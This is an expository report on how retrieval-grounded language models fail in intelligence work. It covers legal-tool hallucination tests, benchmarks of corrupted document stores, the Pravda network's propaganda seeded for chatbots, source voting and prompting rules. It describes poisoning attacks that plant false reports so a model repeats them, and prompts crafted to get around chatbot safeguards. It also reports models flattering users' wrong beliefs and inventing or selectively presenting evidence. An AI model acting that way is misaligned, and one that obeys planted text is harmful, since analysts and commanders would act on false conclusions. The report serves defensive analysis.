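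Military terms are hard to search for because staffs use cover names, abbreviations that differ between services, and place names that translators spell in several ways. A list of equivalent terms helps if someone keeps it current. Grid references are especially difficult because two of them can have nearly identical embeddings but refer to places many kilometres apart, so an exact search is safer for coordinates.

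Reporting is also sparse. A well-known public fact appears on hundreds of web pages, so a search that misses one will find another, but a battery's new position may appear in only one intercept. If four later reports repeat that intercept, they can fill four of the five places in the prompt, and the model may describe them as four independent sources.

Models also seem to guess more when a subject is obscure. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about things that do not exist and others about real but little-known ones, such as paintings in local galleries and research papers with few citations. The models abstained more often when the painting or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess. Models would probably guess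 in the same way about a brigade that the press has mentioned a few times.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

One of the most careful tests of commercial retrieval systems comes from law. Legal archives, like intelligence archives, keep old documents on file after newer ones have overturned them. Vendors had made strong claims about their systems. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

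Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, compiled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools got wrong. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, who had not seen the first marks, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.

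| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Complete answers are either accurate or hallucinated, and incomplete answers are refusals or answers without sources. The last column gives the share of complete answers that were hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have similar overall hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to little more than a third of the questions, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. It searched only articles by its publisher's in-house lawyers, so it often had little relevant material to draw on.

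LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated 43% of the time on the same questions. Retrieval reduced hallucinations by between a quarter and three fifths relative to that baseline. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval a little, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would have made it less likely to abstain.

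Many of the remaining errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in an online game, but the passage only described an announcement by the defendant company. An intelligence summary could easily contain the same kind of error, with an informant's claim presented as the agency's own conclusion.

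Westlaw's tool also repeated points from overturned cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case marked as bad law. A military system would have the same flaw if it left withdrawn reports out of its citations but still passed them to the model, and analysts would then have no source to open for the claims that most need checking.

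Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. The error rates in their study are therefore not estimates for current legal products, and they apply even less to a military archive. The types of error are more likely than the rates to be similar in a military archive, because any large archive contains superseded documents and passages that report someone else's claim.

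### When the evidence falls short

Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they often could not tell whether the evidence was missing or the model had misused it. Joren and colleagues separated these two causes. They call the supplied text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples. They then used it to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets by whether the supplied text was sufficient.

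The supplied text often lacked the information needed to answer the question. In one set, where each question requires two to four linked facts, this was true of 55% of the questions. Large models from 2024 generally did well when the text was sufficient, but when they failed, they tended to give a wrong answer rather than abstain.

Models also abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, from 34% to 31%. Some of this decline is welcome, because documents let a model answer questions it could not answer before.

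Giving a model a few loosely related reports can apparently be worse than giving it none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's smaller model Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, and 66% when its documents contained too little information to answer the question. Questions with insufficient documents may be harder than average, but a sixfold increase is difficult to explain by that alone.

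One remedy is for the system to refuse to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient. On general-knowledge questions, this rule would discard many correct answers, because the models were right 35–62% of the time even with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to what the models had learned in training. Training text is unlikely to contain a battery's current position, so a military staff would lose fewer correct answers under the rule.

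They also tried a finer method that used a simple statistical formula to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence. They withheld any answer whose score fell below a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions the models still answered rose by 2–10%. For Gemma on the multi-step questions, adding the sufficiency label gave no improvement over the confidence estimate alone.

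Joren and colleagues deliberately count text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because a system in daily use has no answer key. An outdated entry like the one for the Minab school would pass as sufficient, and so could a document planted by an enemy. In a broad survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) similarly conclude that methods that detect fabrication by comparing claims with outside documents depend heavily on the quality of those documents.

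### Newer models with and without search

The most direct comparison from 2026 is also by Fan and colleagues, who ran models with and without web search on difficult questions in four fields. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An AI grader then opened the cited sources, in full where possible, and checked whether each existed and supported the claim. For coding questions, the grader looked for invented software packages and functions and marked the whole response wrong if it found one. The table gives the failure rates of the two models tested both with and without search.

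| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved the rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding.

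Search was much better at preventing invented references than at keeping claims faithful to real ones. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims on the research questions that had a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share with content that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. An analyst who confirms only that a cited document exists and is on the right subject has therefore not checked for the more common error, unsupported content, which requires reading the cited passage.

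Part of the explanation may be that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links their searches returned. A military archive full of scanned pages and briefing slides could cause similar trouble unless someone converts the files first.

These rates are high partly because they count a true claim as a failure if its cited source does not support it, and because Fan and colleagues chose subjects on which detailed knowledge is scarce. The grader also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, its judgments about content matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. Both models date from late 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

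Results are much better on easier tasks. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search correctly answers 95.1% of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Leading models did very badly on the same questions without documents in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

Models also make fewer errors when given the data directly. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), the share of findings that models could not have derived from the supplied data averaged 4.1% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for most models in the test. In one recurring error, a query to a hospital database cut off a patient's list of medicines, and models filled in the rest with drugs that doctors usually prescribe for the condition. A model given half of a unit's equipment list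 might similarly complete it from the standard table of organisation.

In the tests that required citations, errors also became more common in later turns of a conversation, and 3–20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared afterwards. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. An analyst who finds a false claim would probably do better to open a new session than to correct the claim and continue.

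### Which errors to reduce first

A simple formula separates the two ways in which a retrieval system goes wrong:

error = s × e1 + (1 − s) × e2

Here s is the share of questions for which the system retrieves sufficient evidence, e1 is the error rate on those questions, and e2 is the error rate on the rest. An abstention does not count as an error.

In an invented example, a system retrieves sufficient evidence for 80% of questions (s) and gets 3% of those wrong (e1), along with 30% of the rest (e2). Its overall error rate is 0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 30%, or 8.4%. Questions with insufficient evidence are a fifth of the total but cause about 70% of the errors. A better search that raised s to 95% would cut the overall error rate to 4.35%, while a better model that halved e1 would only cut it to 7.2%. Halving e2, for instance by making the system abstain more often when evidence is thin, would cut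 it to 5.4%.

At these error rates, misreading good evidence becomes the larger problem only once s exceeds about 91%. The balance also differs between products. Magesh and colleagues often found more than one cause for a hallucinated answer. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. LexisNexis therefore had more to gain from better search, while Westlaw had more to gain from a model that read more accurately.

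A command can estimate s for its own archive without grading the model's written answers. Staff collect 200 past questions for which they know the decisive document, run only the search, and count how often that document appears among the passages that would go to the model. If it appears 160 times, s is about 80%, give or take five or six points. The estimate will be too high because the sample leaves out every question whose decisive document nobody found. Staff should also run the test with an ordinary analyst's access rights, since an administrator's account would find reports that most users can't see.

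### Web search and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, said in its launch announcement for GenAI.mil that grounding the tool in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The department gave no error rate with the claim, and it is unclear whether it has measured the effect on questions its own staff ask.

The likely effect depends on the question. Google Cloud (2025) presented the product as a tool for unclassified business processes, with a search function for an organisation's own documents. The Decoder's *Pentagon debuts GenAI.mil platform with Google while eyeing rival models* also lists intelligence analysis and warfighting among its main uses. For a question with a short public answer, such as the date of a foreign election, web search will usually find enough evidence, and the SimpleQA results suggest that the improvement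 could be dramatic. Web search could also help with some intelligence questions, since the school in Minab, for example, reportedly had its own website.

The current position of an air-defence battery is rarely on the web. A search will still find something about the brigade, perhaps an old news photo or a blog post, and models tend to abstain less when they have text to work from. Suppose a model without documents abstains on most such questions and gets 10% wrong. If web pages are sufficient for only one question in ten, and we use the invented error rates of 3% for sufficient pages and 30% for insufficient ones, grounding would raise the error rate from 10% to 27.3%.

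## Planted, contradictory and degraded sources

If documents contain typing errors, contradictions or material planted by an adversary, a retrieval system passes these on even when it works as intended. Checking an answer against its source won't reveal the fault, because the source contains it too.

### How a document store goes wrong

The fictional air-defence battery has moved from Velm bridge to the sawmill at Harsk. An enemy could try to hide the move by planting a report in the archive that places the battery at a quarry near Orlen. One document can be enough, because the model receives only the few passages the search returns. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, cite an earlier experiment in which more than 90% of such attacks succeeded.

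Propagandists without access to the archive can publish false stories on public websites and rely on search engines and AI systems to find them. According to FDD (2026), a comment from the US think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, state-controlled outlets appear so often in AI answers about international conflicts because they publish a great deal, don't need paywalls and share articles with outlets in developing countries. GenAI.mil searches the web, so it is more exposed to such stories than a closed archive is, unless staff import web reporting into the archive.

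Sources can also contradict each other when nobody is lying. The summary that put the battery at Velm bridge and the image that showed it at Harsk were each correct on their dates. One careful analyst may count four launchers in a picture where another counts six. Deleting either report would lose information, so a good system shows both, with dates.

Document stores also become unreliable without anyone tampering with them. Scanning software misreads digits, withdrawn reports stay on file, and entries go out of date, as the Minab record did. In a civilian example from ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), DeepSeek's model relied on outdated information in 20% of its answers to one set of questions about US elections.

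No single remedy covers all of these problems. A rule that drops old reports won't stop a forger, who can put a recent date on a document, and a filter for suspicious authors will let through an honest but outdated report from 2013.

### The RAGStress benchmark

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues, who work at Amazon, published a test of how much damage different faults in a document store do. They started from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, and turned each of its 14,042 questions into a short reference article that states the right answer. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve damaged versions of every article, with four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

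- *Factual corruption* replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one and keeps the authoritative tone.
- *Contradiction* keeps the right answer but adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- *Numeric typo* drops, adds or swaps a digit in the answer but leaves the letter of the correct option alone.
- *Relevance poisoning* adds two or three sentences on another subject and leaves the answer intact.

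Five models answered 700 of the questions under each of fifteen conditions. In the conditions with documents, they received five retrieved passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Documents supplied | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
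| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

All five models did worse with factually corrupted articles than with no articles. Llama, the weakest model, gained 56 points with uncorrupted articles, but corrupted ones lowered its score almost to 25%, the level expected from random guessing. Adding off-topic text had little effect.

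A model's accuracy without documents poorly predicted how well it resisted false ones. Qwen3 scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 without documents but about 45 points lower with false documents. A command therefore can't use ordinary test scores to pick a model that resists false sources. Opus 4.6, the newest of the five models, resisted best, which is encouraging, but one model doesn't establish a trend.

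Subtle and obvious factual errors did about equal harm. With contradictions, Sonnet 4 fell to 41% when they were moderate but stayed near 56% when they were subtle or obvious. No human checked the severity levels, so the drop at the moderate level may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the contradictions.

Most models did well with the mixed store even though about 79% of the passages it returned were damaged. This doesn't show that models can cope with a store in which four reports out of five are false, because "damaged" doesn't always mean false here. Of the thirteen versions of each article, only three give only a wrong answer, and seven still give the right one without contradiction.

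The test probably understates how much bad sources would harm military work, for two reasons. The models had likely seen many MMLU questions in training, which gave them some reason to doubt a false article, but a model would have no memory of the battery's location to compare with a planted report. Typos also did little harm in the test because the letter of the right option survived, whereas a typo in the digits of a grid reference changes the answer itself.

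However, the prompt gave no hint that the documents might be wrong, so a system that warned its model or checked for conflicts might do better. Yang and colleagues intend the benchmark for comparing models and kinds of damage, and warn against using it to forecast failure rates in a real archive.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of propaganda apparently written for machines is the Pravda network, some 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By one estimate the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Because of this mismatch, researchers suspected that the intended audience was AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

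NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported an audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested each chatbot on 15 false claims spread by the network. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social (he hadn't), six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

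A peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

Much of the gap comes from what each team asked and what it counted. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from the would-be propagandist, and some of them included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Those 150 prompts could in principle account for nearly all of the roughly 151 failures, because the headline figure doesn't separate them from the rest. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas the academic team asked whether the chatbot confirmed the claim. Three of the academic team's 13 questions were easier because they concerned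 broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots.

The audits agree much better on how often chatbots linked to the network's sites than on how often they endorsed its material. Links appeared in 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers (12%) and in 34 of the academic team's 416 (8%), so both teams saw chatbots retrieve this material at fairly similar rates.

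They also disagree about why chatbots cite Pravda. In the academic audit, all 34 citations of Pravda appeared in answers to narrow questions on matters that reputable outlets had not covered, which the researchers call data voids. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because nothing better was available, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. The evidence for the voids is good, but it doesn't rule out grooming, because a network that publishes millions of articles on a wide range of subjects will fill many voids whether or not its owners intend to. The researchers concede that someone may create a void on purpose.

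Later tests support the point about voids. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims to six chatbots. None of the questions asked for misinformation, and the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts 3,000 responses, and Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of responses used the material in ways that could spread it, while 52% rejected or refuted it. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was no longer in use.

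*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, used only questions from known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%.

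| Test | Questions | What counts in the rate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025 | Some broad, most narrow | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| NPR, 2026 | Neutral and leading | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Lasi.lv on Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | Could help spread the claim | 16.6% |
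| GDI, 2026 | Data voids only | Repeats the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |

Military questions tend to resemble the last row. One GDI question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and few reporters cover a single village. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to an unqualified yes. An analyst who asked only once would not have seen this variation.

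### Source lists, signatures and write access

One defence is to control which sources the system may read. GDI tried this by blocking 191 sites for Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to show whether the blocklist affected that number. NewsGuard says blocking falls short because the network keeps adding domains and the stories remain available from the outlets it copies.

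NewsGuard tested its own product in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, which reports that adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" the false claims under test. The ten top chatbots repeated those claims in one answer out of five. If the datasets already listed the claims, the result shows little about how the filters would handle a new one.

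A military archive can instead admit only producers on an approved list. This keeps out new propaganda sites by default, but it can also exclude a true report from an unlisted source. The RAGStress results give a rough upper limit on the benefit, because the clean store is equivalent to a perfect filter. With the clean store, Opus 4.6 scored about 5 points higher than with the mixed one, and Llama 24 points higher.

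An approved list depends on knowing who wrote each document. A digital signature, a code that the producer's computer attaches to a file, identifies the producer and no longer matches the file if anyone changes even one character. If the signature also covers the date, nobody can make an old report look recent without being detected. But a signature doesn't show that a document is accurate. The Minab entry could have carried a valid signature from the right agency, and so could a false report by an officer whom the enemy had recruited.

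The archive's owners can also limit who may add to it, as with MIDB, though this slows corrections. As a compromise, they can let many people submit reports but hold each one in a separate area that the model cannot access until a reviewer releases it.

AI systems also need such limits. Some newer ones keep a memory of earlier sessions and search it later, and Mishra and colleagues list the poisoning of that memory among the main risks. False information can also enter in a more ordinary way, when an analyst files an AI-written summary in the archive. If the summary contains an invented fact, a later search may return the summary as a source. Labelling such summaries and keeping them out of the evidence search would prevent this.

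Yang and colleagues tested no defences and list filtering, provenance tracking and contradiction detection as future work, so their results can't rank these measures.

### Answering from each source separately

A system can also limit the influence of any one document by asking the model the question once per passage, showing it only that passage each time, and then combining the answers. Yang and colleagues cite RobustRAG, which works this way and whose developers offer a mathematical guarantee of its resistance to planted passages.

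Suppose the search returns five passages, one of them planted to support a false answer, and the system accepts an answer only if at least three passages agree on it. If each genuine passage independently yields the right answer 90% of the time (an invented figure), at least three of the four will do so about 95% of the time. With two planted passages, all three genuine ones must be right, which happens about 73% of the time. Three planted passages are enough to get the false answer accepted.

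The method suits questions that many documents answer, unlike the question of where a battery is. The intercept about "umbrellas" and the note on slang show that air-defence launchers are moving to the sawmill only if the model reads them together rather than separately. Voting would also discard a single correct new report in favour of four old ones. A staff could still run both methods and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to read the sources.

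### Three reports with one origin

Voting and corroboration assume that the sources are independent. Suppose three reports now place the battery at the Orlen quarry: a neighbouring brigade's summary, a message from an allied liaison officer and a local news story. All three originate from one phone call from an informant.

Before the reports, the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the battery is at Orlen, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a source of this quality would report the battery there 80% of the time if it were there and 20% of the time if it weren't. One report then multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. Three independent reports would multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving odds of 16 to 1, or about a 94% chance.

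When all three reports rest on the same phone call, the analyst can multiply the odds only once, which brings them to 1 to 1, or 50%. The other two writers would have passed on the call whether it was true or not, so their reports add no evidence. An analyst who counts three sources will tell the commander the claim is nearly certain when its probability is only 50%. If the informant works for the enemy, the probability is lower than that.

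The Pravda network produces copies of this kind, and DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* counts more than 3.7 million articles that repurpose Russian outlets and amplify Telegram channels. In the Volnoye case, Claude found reports from two state outlets, Sputnik and TASS, but noted that both relied on the Russian defence ministry and that it could find no independent confirmation. Analysts can't count on a model to do this every time, but Claude's answer is a good template for what a system should tell them.

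To detect reliably when several reports share a source, software needs a record of where each one came from. When that record is missing, shared wording and mistakes are useful clues. The best remedy is an origin code that stays with the information through every summary and translation. Because agencies hide informants' identities, two reports from the same person can appear to come from two people. A random code for each informant would let the software detect the overlap without revealing a name, but the agencies would have to agree on one set of codes.

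A different kind of evidence is worth more than another copy of the same report. If a new satellite image of the quarry also multiplied the odds by four, it would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, while ten more retellings of the phone call would leave it at 50%. The image would not be fully independent of the informant's story, however, if the enemy had invented that story and parked decoy launchers at Orlen to match it.

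## Prompting rules and permission to say "I do not know"

A false claim can also reach the model through the question. If an analyst asks why a ship is carrying missile parts, the question presents the missile parts as fact, even when every document in the archive is sound. Disciplined prompting is a set of rules to prevent this. The analyst asks a neutral question that assumes no unproven facts and tells the model to use only the supplied sources. The analyst also asks the model to separate reported facts from its own inferences, list evidence against its answer, and say it does not know if the sources don't settle the matter.

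### A leading question rewritten

In a fictional case, an analyst has three reports on the freighter Calder Star. A port log records that it loaded 14 crates at Tarn and sailed on 3 June. The ship's manifest lists irrigation pumps. An informant claims that the crates came from a firm that services missiles. The analyst asks:

> Why is the Calder Star taking missile parts to Port Orsa? Answer in one sentence.

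A sound version is longer:

> Using only the three attached reports, say what the Calder Star was carrying when it left Tarn on 3 June. List what each report states about the cargo, with the report's number and date. Under a separate heading, give any inference you draw and the reports it rests on. List the evidence against that inference, including other cargoes that fit the reports. If the reports do not establish the cargo, answer "I do not know" and list what is missing.

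In the first version, the analyst asks for a reason, so the model will probably supply one, perhaps that Port Orsa is rebuilding its coastal defences. In the second, the analyst asks what the cargo was, so either pumps or missile parts would be an acceptable answer. The second version also leaves out Port Orsa, which none of the reports mentions. It still assumes that the ship left Tarn on 3 June, but the port log records that departure. Every question rests on assumptions, so the analyst has to check them before asking.

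If the model is restricted to three reports, the analyst can check its answer against them. Without that restriction, the model might add that the ship carried weapons in 2019, and the analyst would have no document to check the claim against. But the restriction also excludes useful background, such as what else the firm makes.

The separate heading keeps "an informant claims that a missile firm sent the crates" from turning into "the crates contain missile parts". The request for contrary evidence brings in the manifest, which a summary about missile parts could easily omit. Smugglers forge manifests, so the analyst still has to weigh it. Removing the one-sentence limit leaves room for all this, and the last instruction allows the answer "I do not know", which is correct for these three reports.

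### Invented details in medical questions

The most direct test of a cautionary prompt comes from medicine. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Six models answered every case once under default settings, once with a prompt designed to reduce fabrication, and once at a temperature of zero, producing 5,400 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

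The cautionary prompt lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best performer, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes the caution as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. In the release, one of the senior researchers says errors were cut "nearly in half", but the average rate fell by a third.

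Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, made no significant difference. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. If the most likely continuation treats the invented disease as real, a temperature of zero makes the model do so more consistently. A staff may still want a low temperature so that repeating a query gives much the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

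The same group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). The model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o had, but a single cautionary prompt reduced this to 7.67%, a far better response to a warning than GPT-4o's. This result is for one model and comes from a preprint.

All 300 cases in the first test contained something invented, so the test could not measure how often the warning makes a model dismiss something real. A model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. This limitation matters in intelligence work, where the name of a new missile or unit is real but unfamiliar. A staff that adopts such a warning should test it on a mix of real and invented names.

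A document pasted into the prompt can supply a false detail, just as a planted report in an archive can. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of more than a million prompts in which nine models could repeat false claims from realistic hospital notes.

### False premises, stated opinions and short answers

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) provide the broadest evidence on leading questions outside medicine in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They phrased about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for a cited article supporting the claim. They ran six models with little or no reasoning and again with reasoning, the intermediate working that a model writes before it answers. An AI judge, which they had checked against human annotators, decided whether each answer agreed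 with the claim. The table gives averages over the five strengths.

| Model | False claims rejected, little or no reasoning | False claims rejected, reasoning | True claims affirmed, little or no reasoning | True claims affirmed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
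| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model reject false claims, but the models still left 26–42% of them unchallenged. With the strongest wording, the share was 37–70%. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B rejected more false claims but also affirmed fewer true ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly warns that weak checking of premises makes a model worse at ordinary questions.

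The strongest wording resembles a common staff task, such as writing an assessment, with sources, showing that the ship carries missile parts. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that had supported false claims. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always in response to a request to write something. In 43%, the model presented evidence selectively, left out contrary facts or misrepresented them. This is a good reason to ask for contrary evidence, although the researchers did not test whether asking helps.

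An analyst's own opinion has a similar effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that models agree more with users who make statements than with users who ask questions, especially when the statements are confident and in the first person. Rephrasing the statement as a question reduced this effect more than explicitly telling the model not to just agree. An analyst who suspects missile parts should therefore leave the suspicion out of the prompt rather than state it and add "don't just agree with me". The paper also describes a 2023 experiment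 in which asking "Are you sure?" worsened the performance of all ten models tested. Asking which report supports the claim seems safer, because it doesn't imply that the answer was wrong.

Asking a model to be brief can also make it less reliable. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with either neutral instructions or instructions such as "Answer the question briefly". When told to be brief, eleven models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, probably because a short answer leaves no room to correct a false premise. A staff that needs one line for the commander can let the model answer in full and have an analyst shorten it.

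Le Jeune and colleagues also found that when a request omitted a value that a software tool needed, models tended to invent one. An analyst who asks for ships "near" Port Orsa may get a search with a made-up radius, so the prompt should state the distance.

Leading questions still misled the flagship models of late 2025. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports for Giskard that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved little or not at all on predecessors about 18 months older. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim stated openly, but had no significant advantage when a question assumed it. *HalluScore* (2026) likewise found that false premises in Arabic questions induced errors in every model tested.

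The harm from short answers is less certain today because Berenstein gives no new result for it. Giskard sells AI testing, so it benefits from bad news about models, but Sathyanathan and colleagues, who work at a university, reached a similar conclusion about leading questions.

### When a model should abstain

Permission to abstain is vague unless the model has some rule for when to use it. Models guess partly because ordinary tests don't penalise wrong answers, so a natural rule starts with a penalty. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

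p − (1 − p) × c

Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c = 1, 90% when c = 9, and 99% when c = 99. At 90% confidence with c = 9, nine right answers earn nine points and one wrong answer loses all nine.

The value of c depends on what the staff will do with the answer. If the cargo report only decides where a drone looks next, a mistake wastes a flight, and c = 1 may be reasonable. If a captain will board the ship by force because of the report, c = 99 may be too low. A single threshold for a whole system will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

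Abstaining may also do harm, for instance if the ship will reach port before anyone can look again. If abstaining carries a penalty of a, the threshold falls to (c − a) / (1 + c), which is 80% when c = 9 and a = 1.

### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

The rule works only if the system is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose that a system gives 200 answers at a stated 90% and only 140 (70%) are right. Although the rule is correct, with c = 9 this overconfident system scores 140 − 9 × 60 = −400, when abstaining on all 200 would have scored zero.

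A staff can measure calibration by recording the model's stated confidence on several hundred past questions and comparing it with how often the answers were right. If answers at a stated 97% are right only 90% of the time, a staff that wants 90% accuracy can set the cut-off at 97%. The past questions have to be similar to the ones the staff will ask, since a model that is well calibrated on geography may be badly calibrated on ships' cargoes. Staff should also repeat the measurement when the supplier changes the model.

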